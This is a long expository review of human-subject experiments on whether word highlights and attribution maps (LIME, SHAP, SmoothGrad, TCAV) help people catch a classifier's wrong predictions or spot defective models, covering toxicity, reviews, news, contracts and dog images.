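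To find out which happens, researchers compare people who work alone, people who see the model's predictions, and people who see the predictions with highlights. The difference between the last two groups is the effect of the highlights. Comparing the group that sees highlights with people working alone would also include the effect of the predictions, which is much larger.

Highlights can raise people's overall accuracy just by making them accept more of the model's predictions, even if they get no better at telling which ones to reject. Studies therefore need to score people's responses to right and wrong predictions separately. Suppose highlights persuade people to accept six more predictions in every hundred, whether right or wrong, in a task with two possible answers. If the model is right 87% of the time, people gain 5.2 correct answers per hundred and lose 0.8, so their accuracy rises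 by 4.4 percentage points. If the model is right half the time, they gain three and lose three, so their accuracy doesn't change.

Lai and Tan's 2018 experiment with invented hotel reviews had this problem. People were 61.9% accurate when they saw only the classifier's label, and about 75% accurate when they were also told that the classifier was about 87% accurate. Showing a heat map instead of that statement gave about the same accuracy. But anyone who accepted every label would have been about 87% accurate, so any display that made people accept more labels would have raised their accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) lists this experiment and seven others in which explanations seemed to help. People with the AI's help did not do better than the AI alone in any of them.

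### An adviser that is usually wrong

Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020) ruled out this route to higher accuracy in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity* by choosing comments that the model often got wrong. Their 480 crowdworkers, recruited in 2018, each read 48 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. For each comment, they guessed what share of a panel of 54 people had called it toxic, choosing one of four bands from "small minority" to "large majority". The model chose the right band for 37.5% of the comments, and people working alone did so for 54.4%. The researchers warned the crowdworkers in the instructions that the model was "not entirely reliable".

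Each row of the table covers 80 participants. A false negative is a toxic comment that a participant judged harmless, and a false positive is a harmless comment that a participant judged toxic.

| Participants saw | Correct | Agreed with model | False negatives | False positives | Seconds per comment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comment only | 54.4% | 43.2% | 27.6% | 17.9% | 10.2 |
| Highlights | 51.4% | 43.6% | 35.3% | 13.3% | 9.8 |
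| Prediction | 52.5% | 53.5% | 31.5% | 16.0% | 11.9 |
| Prediction and highlights | 52.4% | 53.3% | 33.7% | 13.9% | 10.0 |

Seeing the model's predictions made people agree with it more often, so they were more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Adding highlights changed neither their agreement nor their accuracy. The experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a five-point difference in accuracy, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

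Unfaithful highlights probably don't explain this result. The model consisted of two recurrent networks, an older type that includes LSTMs. One network selected words, and the other made its prediction from those words alone. The highlights therefore showed exactly which words the second network received, though not why the first network selected them.

Carton and colleagues also tested highlights from a separate, simpler classifier, which marked words such as "morons" wherever they occurred. These highlights did not necessarily match the model's predictions, yet people who saw them had almost the same accuracy (51.8%) and agreement (53.1%). This resembles the earlier results with placebo explanations, but the test was weak because the model predicted that about half the comments were not toxic, and those comments had little or no highlighting in any version.

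When the model predicted that a comment was not toxic, it usually highlighted nothing, so readers had no evidence to question. Highlights made people somewhat less likely to agree with "toxic" predictions and more likely to agree with "not toxic" ones. When shown without predictions, highlights significantly increased false negatives, from 27.6% to 35.3%, and reduced false positives, so a moderator who worried mainly about missing abuse would have been better off without them. Carton and colleagues suggest that people concentrated on the highlighted words and paid less attention to the rest.

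Seeing only the model's predictions slowed people down, presumably because they had to reconcile those predictions with their own judgments. Adding highlights removed the delay.

### Beer, books and law-school questions

Bansal and colleagues designed their study so that the model and people had similar accuracy and each could correct some of the other's mistakes. Some crowdworkers judged whether each of 50 beer or book reviews was positive, with advice from RoBERTa and words highlighted by LIME. Others answered 20 questions from the American law-school admission test. No automatic method gave reasonable explanations for these questions, so a researcher wrote a short argument for each possible answer. Each condition had about 100 participants, who learned after every item whether they had been right.

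The comparison group saw RoBERTa's prediction and its confidence. This was a demanding baseline because, in each set of reviews, seven of the eight wrong predictions were among the 25 with the lowest confidence. Accuracy on beer reviews was 82% for people working alone, 84% for RoBERTa, 89% for people who saw its prediction and confidence, and 88% for people who also saw highlights for the predicted class. Explanations made no significant difference to overall accuracy on any of the three tasks.

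The results for wrong advice differed between tasks:

| Task | Explanation | Wrong predictions | Accuracy on those items, compared with prediction and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | Highlights | 8 of 50 | Lower |
| Book reviews | Highlights | 8 of 50 | About 5% higher |
| Law-school questions | Written argument | 7 of 20 | Lower |

Bansal and colleagues conclude that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether or not it was correct. For highlights, this conclusion rests on eight wrong predictions about beer reviews, while results for the eight about book reviews showed the opposite. The researchers suggest that RoBERTa's mistakes on books were easy for most people to see, so participants learned to discount its advice. In a sample of written comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for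 beer reviews and 11% for the law-school questions.

One of the book reviews, which began with praise but ended with criticism, suggests how a highlight can mislead. The AI wrongly recommended "positive", and someone who saw only the most positive sentence highlighted could easily have stopped there and missed the ending. In some conditions, participants therefore also saw highlights for the opposite class, either on every review or only when the AI was unsure. These extra highlights had seemed to reduce the harm from wrong advice in a pilot study, but neither version significantly improved overall accuracy in the main study.

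Choosing the highlighted words by hand didn't help either. One of the researchers picked the most convincing phrase for each possible answer. On beer reviews, 53% of participants found these explanations useful, compared with 38% for the same display with LIME's choices, but those participants were not significantly more accurate. Bansal and colleagues suspect that explanations shouldn't aim to be as convincing as possible, because a convincing case for a wrong answer can mislead the user.

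### A task that takes effort

Reviews may be a poor test of explanations. In *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP*, Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) argue that people don't really rely on a model for a short, easy text, because they already know the answer. They judged only 17 of 53 datasets from research on explaining language models suitable for studying reliance. A suitable task needed a real use, realistic texts, and enough difficulty or length to make help worthwhile. Only four of the 17 also involved more than a low risk and had no quality problems.

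From those four, they chose checking claims about non-disclosure agreements. Given a contract and a claim, such as "the recipient may keep copies of confidential documents," a person decides whether the contract supports the claim, contradicts it or doesn't mention it. The model was Flan-T5-3B, a 2022 language model that they trained further for the task. Its overall F1 score was 90 out of 100, but when it answered that a contract contradicted a claim, it was right 69% of the time.

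In the most realistic of the older experiments, participants had to spend at least 90 seconds on each case and could reveal the model's prediction only after a delay. They gave a first answer, then saw the explanation and gave a final one. This experiment also found no benefit from highlights or from a display of influential training examples, compared with showing only the model's prediction and confidence.

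### A 2026 experiment on news

Yao (July 2026) directly tested token-level SHAP explanations in a master's thesis at Leiden University, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation* (XAI stands for explainable AI). Seventy people each judged whether 25 short news items were true or fake, giving 1,750 judgements in all. For each item, they answered and rated their confidence from 0 to 100, saw one of five displays, then answered and rated their confidence again. Each person saw five items with each display, and Yao rotated the items so that each appeared equally often with every display.

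One display had no AI advice. Another showed a RoBERTa classifier's prediction and the probability the classifier assigned to it. A static display added SHAP highlights for all the words at once. A sequential display revealed the 24 highest-scoring tokens, three with each click of a button. The last display was also sequential but added a boundary cue, a warning that the model "may fail on satire, ambiguous framing, or unfamiliar events".

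Yao chose the 25 items so that the classifier was wrong on ten of them. Each display with advice therefore appeared with 140 wrong predictions and 210 right ones.

| Display | Ended up agreeing with wrong advice | Switched to wrong advice | Ended up agreeing with right advice | Average change in confidence | Median seconds on the display |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | 60.7% | 32.1% | 91.4% | +5.1 | 2.6 |
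| Static highlights | 61.4% | 32.9% | 91.0% | +8.1 | 4.0 |
| Sequential highlights | 58.6% | 22.1% | 94.3% | +10.3 | 7.8 |
| Sequential with boundary cue | 52.1% | 27.1% | 87.6% | +4.6 | 8.8 |

The predictions themselves had a large effect. People changed their answer in about 20% of cases when they saw a prediction, nearly always towards it, and in 3.1% of cases when they saw none.

Static highlights made no visible difference to how often people ended up agreeing with wrong advice. The rates with and without them were 60.7% and 61.4%, a gap of one judgement out of 140. Yao's statistical model, which allows for differences between people, items and first answers, gives an odds ratio of 1.04, where 1 means no difference. The 95% interval runs from 0.72 to 1.50, so highlights could lower the odds of agreeing with wrong advice by as much as 28% or raise them by as much as 50%. The experiment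 shows no sign of a benefit, but it can't rule out a modest one.

Average confidence rose by 8.1 points with static highlights and 5.1 without them, although final accuracy was about the same (70.0% and 70.6%). Yao reports no interval for this difference in confidence gains, and some of the extra confidence may have been justified. Yao also scores each answer using the Brier score, the squared difference between a person's confidence and the truth, so lower is better. When the advice was right, the average score was 0.111 with static highlights and 0.136 with the prediction alone. When the advice was wrong, the scores were 0.413 and 0.407. People may therefore have become more confident mainly in correct answers, but both differences could be due to chance.

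### Slower highlights and a warning

People switched to the classifier's wrong prediction in 31 of the 140 cases with sequential highlights, compared with 46 with static highlights. Part of that gap arose because more people in the sequential condition had already chosen the same wrong answer as the classifier (at least 51 cases, compared with 40 in the static condition), so fewer could switch. Among people who had first disagreed with the wrong advice, about 35% switched with sequential highlights and 46% with static ones.

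That is still a sizeable difference, but it could be due to chance, since the odds ratio for giving way was 0.71 with an interval from 0.40 to 1.27. If the difference is real, the order of the highlights might not be the cause. People spent nearly twice as long on the sequential display and had to click up to eight times to see all of it, so a pause of the same length might have worked as well.

The boundary cue produced the lowest final agreement with wrong advice, 52.1%, but this figure overstates the cue's benefit. Before seeing the advice, participants in that condition had chosen the classifier's wrong answer in no more than 40 cases, compared with at least 51 for the sequential display without the cue. That gap is larger than the nine-case difference in final agreement. After adjusting for first answers, Yao's model gave an odds ratio of 0.93 for final agreement (interval 0.54 to 1.61).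 People who had first disagreed with wrong advice were, if anything, slightly more likely to switch to it with the cue (odds ratio 1.14, interval 0.64 to 2.03).

The cue may also have made people less likely to accept correct advice. When the advice was correct, final agreement was 87.6% with the cue and 94.3% without it. Among people who initially disagreed with correct advice, the odds of accepting it were 0.35 times as high with the cue as without it (interval 0.11 to 1.12). Yao calls this a possible trade-off. People can't tell from a general warning which predictions to doubt, so it would not be surprising if some of them rejected good advice along with bad.

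Unlike the four older studies, this student thesis hasn't been peer reviewed. Yao recruited participants through personal networks, student communities and online forums, and didn't check whether they had looked at the highlights or understood the colours. Each person saw only about two wrong predictions per display, and all the wrong predictions came from the same ten items. The intervals were computed with variational Bayes, which tends to make them too narrow. But Yao recorded participants' first answers, kept the advice the same across displays and made the data public. The result for static highlights agrees with the older experiments, so the case against static highlights doesn't depend on this thesis. The results for the other two displays have no such support here and are best treated as ideas to test in a larger study.

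### When is checking cheaper than solving?

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) offers a reply to these results by treating over-reliance as partly a choice about effort. On this view, people accept wrong advice when working out the answer takes more effort than it seems worth, and an explanation changes their behaviour only if it makes the advice easier to check.

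Suppose a model is wrong in one case out of five and each mistake costs the user 50 cents. Accepting every prediction then costs an average of ten cents a case. If solving a case takes 15 cents' worth of effort, the user does better to accept everything. If an explanation lets the user catch every mistake for five cents' worth of effort, checking becomes the cheapest option and over-reliance disappears. But if the explanation is so hard to follow that checking takes 12 cents' worth of effort, the user goes back to accepting everything. If the task is so easy that solving it takes only four cents' worth, the user solves it and ignores the explanation.

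In the paper's experiments, people used the explanations when the task was harder, and over-reliance fell compared with seeing the prediction alone. Over-reliance rose when the explanations were harder to understand, and fell when people could earn a bonus for doing the task properly. People were also willing to give up some money to work with an AI that gave more understandable explanations. On this account, earlier studies found no benefit because their explanations saved too little effort, and a better explanation of a harder task could reduce over-reliance.

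Highlighted words rarely give readers a quick way to check a model's answer. Some other explanations do, such as the explanation that 8,633 is not a prime number because it equals 89 × 97. Finding those factors by hand takes a while, but anyone can multiply them in under a minute and see whether the explanation is wrong.

With a short text, checking a model's answer takes nearly the same work as finding the answer yourself. To tell whether a highlighted "wonderful" is sincere or sarcastic, a person has to read the sentence around it, and by then they usually know whether the review is positive. Bansal and colleagues' participants took about 17 seconds per review. In their comments, 9% mentioned using the highlights to read faster, and only 5% mentioned using them to check the AI's reasoning. Carton and colleagues' participants also saved time with highlights but didn't catch more mistakes.

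The highlights beside a wrong answer can also look much like those beside a right one. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of harmful-content detection, SHAP gave high scores to insults in comments that the model rightly called toxic. In some comments that the model wrongly called toxic, SHAP gave high scores to single words, such as swearing or political jargon, that were harmless in context. One such comment was a sarcastic remark about a politician who looked down on "us poor, deplorable masses". A highlight can show a moderator which word to think about, but the moderator must still judge how the word is meant, which is the hard part. An explanation of the meaning may help more. In *BiasX*, by Zhang, Nanduri and colleagues, written accounts of what a post implied helped people judge subtle cases.

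For some tasks, highlighting words can't give people the knowledge they need to check the model's answer, because that knowledge isn't in the text. Yao's classifier labelled as fake a true report that a blue-ringed octopus has enough venom to kill 26 adults, which people can't judge without knowing about octopuses. Across all the displays, the share of participants who got this item right fell from 67% to 44%.

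Highlights are most likely to help people catch wrong answers about long documents. If a model answers that a contract forbids copying and highlights one clause, a person can read that clause instead of the whole contract. This check could work even when the model has misread the clause. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues were surprised to find that the explanations pointed to the correct evidence in cases where the model had probably made a mistake. Highlights don't save any reading when the model answers that the contract doesn't mention copying, because confirming that requires reading the whole contract.

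Their finding that highlights didn't help is therefore weaker evidence than it first appears against the idea that people check more when highlights make checking easier. Participants saw the highlights only after giving a first answer, by which point they had spent at least 90 seconds on the contract. This order isolates what highlights add to a person's own judgement, but it removes the saving that was supposed to make people check. Carton and colleagues and Bansal and colleagues showed highlights from the start, but on texts that took seconds to read. None of these experiments measured how well people caught wrong advice about a long document when they had highlights from the start.

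## Do attributions reveal to their readers that a model is defective?

A developer deciding whether to release a classifier has an easier job than a moderator who must catch its individual mistakes. If the classifier relies on the wrong word in hundreds of predictions, the developer only has to notice that word once. Heat maps can also reveal faults that don't show up in accuracy figures. The newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting" did well on held-out posts because they had the same quirk as the training posts.

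### Words that don't belong

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on people and on simulated users, which were programs that recognized every bad feature. In one test, the researchers planted ten meaningless features in the training data, and the program marked each of them as untrustworthy whenever it appeared in an explanation. The program chose the better of two classifiers more reliably with LIME than with a simpler method. The explanations therefore contained useful information, but the test assumed that the user would recognize bad features, which is where a person is most likely to fail.

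For their first experiment with people, the researchers trained one classifier on the original newsgroup posts and another on posts with many of the misleading words removed. They then tested both on websites about atheism and Christianity.

| Training posts | Accuracy on held-out posts | Accuracy on websites |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

A developer who went by held-out accuracy would release the worse classifier. Four groups of 100 crowdworkers, who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts, saw both classifiers' explanations for six posts. Each explanation showed up to six words. The crowdworkers then chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. The explanations came from LIME or from a simpler deletion method, and the posts were either random or selected so that their explanations covered as many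 important words as possible without repetition. All four groups were good at choosing the better classifier, and the group with LIME and selected posts did best.

No group saw random highlights, so the experiment can't show how much the real ones contributed. The side-by-side display also made the task easier than judging one classifier alone, because "Posting" looks worse beside a more sensible word.

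In the second experiment, ten crowdworkers each read ten explanations of the worse classifier and marked words for deletion. The researchers retrained the classifier without those words, showed each new version to five more people, and repeated the process once, which produced 250 classifiers. Each round took a person 3.6 minutes on average. Accuracy on the websites rose, although the workers didn't know the websites existed. Deleting words that a classifier ignores would change little, so the improvement suggests that LIME had found words the classifier was using. But the workers only had to spot words unrelated to religion, which they could have done with any list of words. A comparison with randomly chosen words would have shown how much of the improvement was due to LIME.

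In the best-known experiment, which used photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to call an animal a wolf if there was snow behind it and a husky otherwise. They showed ten photographs with the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course. The classifier misidentified two of the animals, a husky on snow and a wolf without snow. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations.

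| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The study had no group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of this change may have come from the second look. The model's two mistakes were also a clue to the answer. Even so, the rise from 12 to 25 is large, and people are unlikely to misread a highlighted patch of snow.

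### A worse classifier that looks reasonable

Many bad classifiers don't rely on a cue as absurd as "Posting". Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019), in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, tested whether highlights expose less obvious faults. They trained two convolutional networks, an older type of neural network, to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and two more to classify scientific abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics. They weakened one review network by stopping its training after one pass through the data instead of eight. They weakened one abstract network by training it on a single specialty from each subject, such as only quantum physics for physics. In both pairs, the weaker network's F1 score was 0.09 lower.

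Participants saw a text to which both networks had given the same label, with each network's top three words or phrases highlighted, and chose the more reasonable network. Crowdworkers judged the reviews, and students and graduates in relevant subjects judged the abstracts. A correct choice scored 1 if the participant was confident and 0.5 if not, a wrong choice lost the same amount, and "no preference" scored zero. These were the average scores for some of the nine methods:

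| Highlights | Reviews | Abstracts, both networks right | Abstracts, both networks wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | 0.02 | −0.05 | −0.17 |
| Random phrases | 0.02 | −0.16 | −0.07 |
| LIME | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| LRP, phrases | −0.07 | 0.24 | −0.01 |
| DeepLIFT, phrases | 0.06 | 0.22 | −0.10 |
| Grad-CAM-Text, phrases | 0.07 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

On reviews, even the best method was not significantly better than random highlights. On abstracts that both networks had classified correctly, people did somewhat better with phrases from LRP and DeepLIFT, two methods that pass the output back through the network's layers to the input. A score of 0.24 would mean 62% correct choices and 38% wrong ones if everyone had been confident. But each score for the abstracts is based on only 50 answers, and the benefit disappeared when both networks were wrong.

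An undertrained review network probably still relies on words like "great" and "broken" but weighs them badly, so its highlights look much like those of a better network. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni also found that participants preferred explanations with more highlighted text and rated phrases lower if they began or ended in odd places. Those preferences have little to do with which network is better. Their participants judged one text at a time, while Ribeiro and colleagues' crowdworkers could look for a pattern across six posts.

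LIME did very well on a different task in the same study. Participants saw only three highlighted fragments from a text that a well-trained network had classified with high confidence, and guessed its label. LIME's fragments scored about 0.7 on the same scale, and 0.64 when the network's label was wrong. LIME was therefore good at finding words that suited the network's label, whether or not it was correct. Such words make a prediction easy to understand, but may also make a poor network look sensible.

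### Quality testers for a dog classifier

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. The participants came from a university mailing list, and more than 80% had some experience with machine learning. They saw photographs of dogs with the predicted breeds and attribution maps, then rated how ready the classifier was to be sold on a scale from 1 to 5.

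One classifier was sound. Another had learned to recognize each dog breed by the image background, such as blue sky for chihuahuas and snow for Great Pyrenees. A third was trained on random labels, and a fourth was missing the trained weights in its last layer. In a fifth condition, the sound classifier labeled breeds that were not in its training data.

Participants firmly rejected the classifiers that got the dog breeds wrong, and most said they did so because of the predictions, not the attribution maps. That was sensible, since anyone who knows dogs can reject a classifier that calls a beagle a pug. Adebayo and colleagues acknowledge that people might behave differently on an unfamiliar task.

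The background classifier is a better test of the maps because it probably labelled most of its photographs correctly. These were the average ratings:

| Attribution method | Sound classifier | Background classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

In Adebayo and colleagues' study, participants rated the background classifier at least 1.5 points lower than the sound one when shown plain gradient or SmoothGrad maps, but slightly higher when shown Integrated Gradients maps. The paper's conclusion that participants failed to identify defective models from the attributions is therefore too harsh for the first two methods. With each of the three methods, most participants said that the background classifier's maps had not highlighted the part of the image they expected, yet some of them still recommended the classifier.

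The study had no group without maps, so even the lower ratings are hard to attribute to the maps. Every Great Pyrenees stood in snow, and some participants may have noticed that from the photographs alone.

Other defects left few visible signs in the maps. When the researchers trained a network to tell birds from dogs with 10% of its labels wrong, its maps for the mislabelled photographs looked much like those from a network trained on the correct labels. A label isn't part of the picture, so a map has no obvious place to show that it is wrong. Some attribution methods also gave nearly the same map after the researchers randomized the upper layers of a network, so readers can't use those methods to detect damage to those layers.

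### Cues that nobody suspects

In the dog and snow experiments, the defect was easy to see. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) studied whether people notice a spurious cue they have no reason to suspect. A spurious cue, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray, predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. About half of the study's 200 participants had trained a machine learning model. The researchers randomly chose which participants to warn about possible spurious cues. Participants rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use.

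Some saw SmoothGrad maps. Others saw the training images that had most influenced a prediction, or results from TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user supplies as example images. The median ratings were:

| Participants saw | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Defective, no warning | Defective, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
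| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the defective classifier, and only when warned that there might be a spurious cue. SmoothGrad maps seem to have made people more doubtful of the defective classifier, but their median rating was 3, the middle of the scale, with or without the warning. Such a warning helps less than knowing which cue to look for.

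In an automatic test with no readers, Adebayo and colleagues also compared maps with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted cue, on a scale where identical maps score 1. When the image contained a hospital-style tag and the network relied on it, four attribution methods scored between 0.47 and 0.88. When the cue was a blurred background, they scored between 0.13 and 0.35.

Knowing what to look for can also lead a reader to conclude that a sound network is defective. When the researchers gave tagged images to networks that ignored the tag, the maps scored between 0.41 and 0.81. On dog photographs, the plain gradient scored 0.76 for the sound network and 0.71 for the defective one. A reader who suspected the tag would have found it highlighted for both networks.

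The researchers identified defective networks more directly, by adding the tag to images that the network had assigned to other classes and counting how often it switched its prediction to the class associated with the tag. They classed a network as defective if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue and class. A developer who suspects a cue can run the same test without a heat map.

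*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the pessimistic conclusion, arguing that some explanations may be effective even for unknown cues. It proposes a way to score how effective each explanation method is. A good score would mean that the method's output carries information about the defect, but readers might still not recognize the defect.

### When a defect is visible in text

These results fit together if readers can detect a defect only when it appears as a visibly wrong feature that they know to look for. "Posting" and the snow met this condition. Nobody had told the crowdworkers or students about those cues, but the crowdworkers had to predict which classifier would work in the real world, and the students had seen two revealing mistakes. The undertrained review network had no obviously wrong feature. The false ages in Kaur and colleagues' census study produced an obvious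 spike, but most of the data scientists didn't question it. Meeting the condition may still not be enough, since some testers noticed odd maps and recommended the background classifier anyway.

Both studies by Adebayo and colleagues used images, so their numbers don't transfer to text. They cite a similar test on text, in which Bastings and colleagues planted cues in classifiers' training data and found that the best attribution method depended on the task, the cue and the dataset. That test did not measure readers' judgments.

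The condition should also apply to text. A header word resembles the hospital tag, because a heat map can colour it and a reader can see that it doesn't belong. A cue that no single token contains, such as the length of a review, would resemble the blurred background. If a classifier has learned that long reviews are negative, the colour may spread thinly over the whole text or fall on arbitrary words.

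Text also has misleading cues that look relevant. For example, a classifier might label as negative every review that mentions a refund, including "They gave me a refund within an hour, brilliant service." A highlighted "refund" looks sensible in most negative reviews, so a reader might look at dozens of heat maps without suspecting a defect. People know that a dog classifier should use the part of the image that shows the dog, but they have vaguer expectations about which words a sentiment classifier should use.

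Readers also have to see a text that contains the cue. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, so six random posts from a similar collection would have about a 77% chance of including it at least once. For a cue that occurs in 1% of posts, the chance is 6%. Ribeiro and colleagues' selection procedure should help with common cues, because it favours words that matter in many predictions, but it could still miss a rare cue. False alarms like those Adebayo and colleagues reported could plausibly occur with text too, because an attribution method that favours the start of a text could highlight header words whether or not the classifier used them.

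### Predicting what the model will do next

Readers might detect a defect they had not thought of if explanations taught them how the model behaves in general. Researchers call a model simulatable if a person can predict its output on new inputs. In a forward test, the person sees a new film review and predicts the model's label. In a counterfactual test, they see a review with the model's label and an explanation, then predict the model's label for an edited version.

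People can do well on such tests without understanding the model. If a model is right 90% of the time, they can predict most of its labels by judging the reviews themselves. LIME's display also includes the predicted probability, so a person who sees it during the test can read off the answer. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided both problems by balancing the test items between right and wrong predictions and, in the forward test, explaining only the training examples. They also measured how well each person predicted the model's labels before and after seeing explanations.

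The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. The models were neural networks that classified film reviews by sentiment and people in census tables by income. With the reviews, participants correctly predicted 62.7% of the labels before seeing explanations. LIME raised that by 1.0 percentage point, with a 95% interval from about −9 to +11, and none of the other four methods produced a clear gain. With the tables, LIME raised accuracy from 70.7% by 11.3 points (p = 0.014). One likely reason for the difference is that every row of a table has the same few features, so a weight learned from one person helps with the next. A new review may contain none of the words in the earlier explanations.

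Hase and Bansal also found a 9.5-point gain in counterfactual tests for a method that compares each input with a similar known case (p = 0.032). But they report 20 comparisons on overlapping data, and chance alone would produce about one significant result in 20. The intervals are wide, so LIME could still give a useful amount of help with text.

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) describes a study of text classifiers in which participants could change a text and immediately see how the prediction and explanation changed. They then had to edit texts to make the model less confident in its original label. This more active approach is closer to how a developer would investigate a suspicious word.

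### Explanations that people like

Hase and Bansal also asked participants to rate how well each explanation showed the reasons for the model's behaviour, because asking people which explanations help them would be much easier than testing whether they can predict the model. The ratings did not predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual test.

Participants gave some of the highest ratings to a display that combined LIME with three other kinds of explanation. But the display improved their predictions by only 3.8 points on reviews and 0.3 on tables, and neither gain was significant. Participants may have liked it because it gave them more to read, much as Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni's participants preferred explanations with more highlighted text.

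Helpfulness was hard to measure precisely with so few people, so a weak link between helpfulness and ratings could have gone unnoticed. Still, a developer who chose an explanation tool by its ratings would have had no good evidence that it helped people understand the model. A better way to choose would be to plant a known defect in a model and count how many testers find it with each tool.

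## When do people distrust an explanation that is accurate?

People may trust an accurate heat map, or the classifier it explains, less than it deserves when the classifier has learned a real pattern that they don't know about, because the map then highlights words that look wrong to them. A developer who rejects a classifier because its heat maps highlight "Posting" is still following a sensible rule, since a word that no reasonable person would rely on often points to a fault.

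An accurate explanation can lead people to discount an AI's prediction if it highlights a feature they consider poor evidence. *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) describes this response among participants who thought aloud as they made decisions with an AI's help. It was one of three kinds of intuition behind decisions to override the AI, along with a strong feeling about the right answer and a sense of the AI's limitations. Overriding the AI because of a feature can catch mistakes, but only if the person is right about the feature. Overall, however, the feature-based explanations in that study increased over-reliance.

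### A negative word in positive reviews

In reviews of some products, the word "problems" is evidence that the customer was happy. These invented counts show how that can be true:

| How the review uses "problems" | Five-star reviews | One-star reviews |
|---|---|---|
| "no more problems", "without any problems" | 620 | 40 |
| "problems with", "problems since" | 80 | 260 |
| Total | 700 | 300 |

If the whole collection has equal numbers of five-star and one-star reviews, a review picked at random has a 50% chance of being positive, while one that contains "problems" has a 70% chance. Customers with a faulty product may prefer to name the fault, such as a leak or a crack, so "problems" would appear mostly in reviews by satisfied customers. A positive weight for "problems" would then be correct in a classifier that treats each word separately.

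Suppose a sentiment classifier labels the review "No problems so far" as positive, and the heat map colours "problems" green to show that it supports that label. The map is accurate, because deleting the word would lower the predicted probability of a positive review. A reader who expected red might still conclude that something was broken. The same classifier would count "problems" as positive in "Problems since the first week". The green would be just as accurate there, but the reader would be right to think the classifier was relying on a bad reason.

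### Three hundred people and their puzzling words

Qu, Arguello and Wang (2024), in *Why is “Problems” Predictive of Positive Sentiment?*, studied words like “problems” in Amazon reviews. They trained a logistic regression, a kind of linear classifier, for each of five product categories, using 200,000 one-star and five-star reviews. Each classifier reached an F1 score of at least 0.90 on new reviews from its own category.

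The researchers searched for puzzling words automatically by using BART to rate how positive each heavily weighted word sounded, then looking for words whose tone was unclear or conflicted with their weight. For example, "fit" sounds positive, but it predicted bad reviews of car products because buyers mention fit mainly when a part doesn't fit. The study's 300 crowdworkers gave their first impressions of 600 words, with five people judging each word. Their impressions had a correlation of 0.91 with BART's ratings, so designers can use a language model to identify words that are likely to puzzle readers.

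Each crowdworker then judged four puzzling words without knowing the classifier's weights. For each one, they said whether it suggested a positive or negative review, listed situations in which a customer might use it that way, and decided whether an AI system should treat it as strong evidence. Fifty people saw only the word. They got its direction right half the time, and a quarter of the time they got the direction right and also accepted the word as strong evidence. Random answers would have given the same results.

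The other five groups, also of 50, each had one or two aids. One was a pie chart showing the share of reviews containing the word that were positive. Another showed 25 positive and 25 negative reviews containing the word, and a third listed common phrases, such as "no more problems", under each sentiment. The table shows which aids made a significant difference compared with seeing only the word.

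| Aid | Right direction | Right direction and accepted as strong evidence | Valid situations listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pie chart | Better | Better | No clear gain |
| Reviews | No clear gain | Better | Better |
| Phrases | Better | No clear gain (p = 0.056) | Better |
| Reviews and pie chart | Better | Better | No clear gain |
| Phrases and pie chart | Better | Better | Better |

At the end, participants compared their answers with the classifier's and rated their trust in its ability to predict sentiment. Both combinations significantly raised that trust. The pie chart alone did not, even though it showed the direction of each word. None of the aids made people more confident in their own answers.

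These results are seriously limited because every word in the main test was strong evidence. "Yes" was always the right answer, so an aid that made people accept anything would have scored well. Qu and colleagues raise a similar concern about the pie chart, which persuaded people to accept words without helping them explain why those words were predictive. Including words that the classifier had no good reason to use would have shown whether the aids improved people's judgement or only made them more willing to accept any word. The study also can't show how often people reject accurate heat maps in ordinary use, because participants judged isolated words that the researchers had chosen because they were puzzling.

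### Why "Chicago" suggests a fake

Readers who see the phrase "no problems" can tell why "problems" can be positive, but some predictive words remain puzzling even in context. *Why is "Chicago" Predictive of Deceptive Reviews?* used 800 genuine reviews of Chicago hotels and 800 that crowdworkers had invented. A logistic regression separated them with an F1 score of 0.88. "Chicago", "luxury" and "husband" suggested an invented review, while "bathroom", "floor" and "Priceline" suggested a genuine one. "Chicago" is probably predictive because people who invent reviews often give the hotel's full name, including the city.

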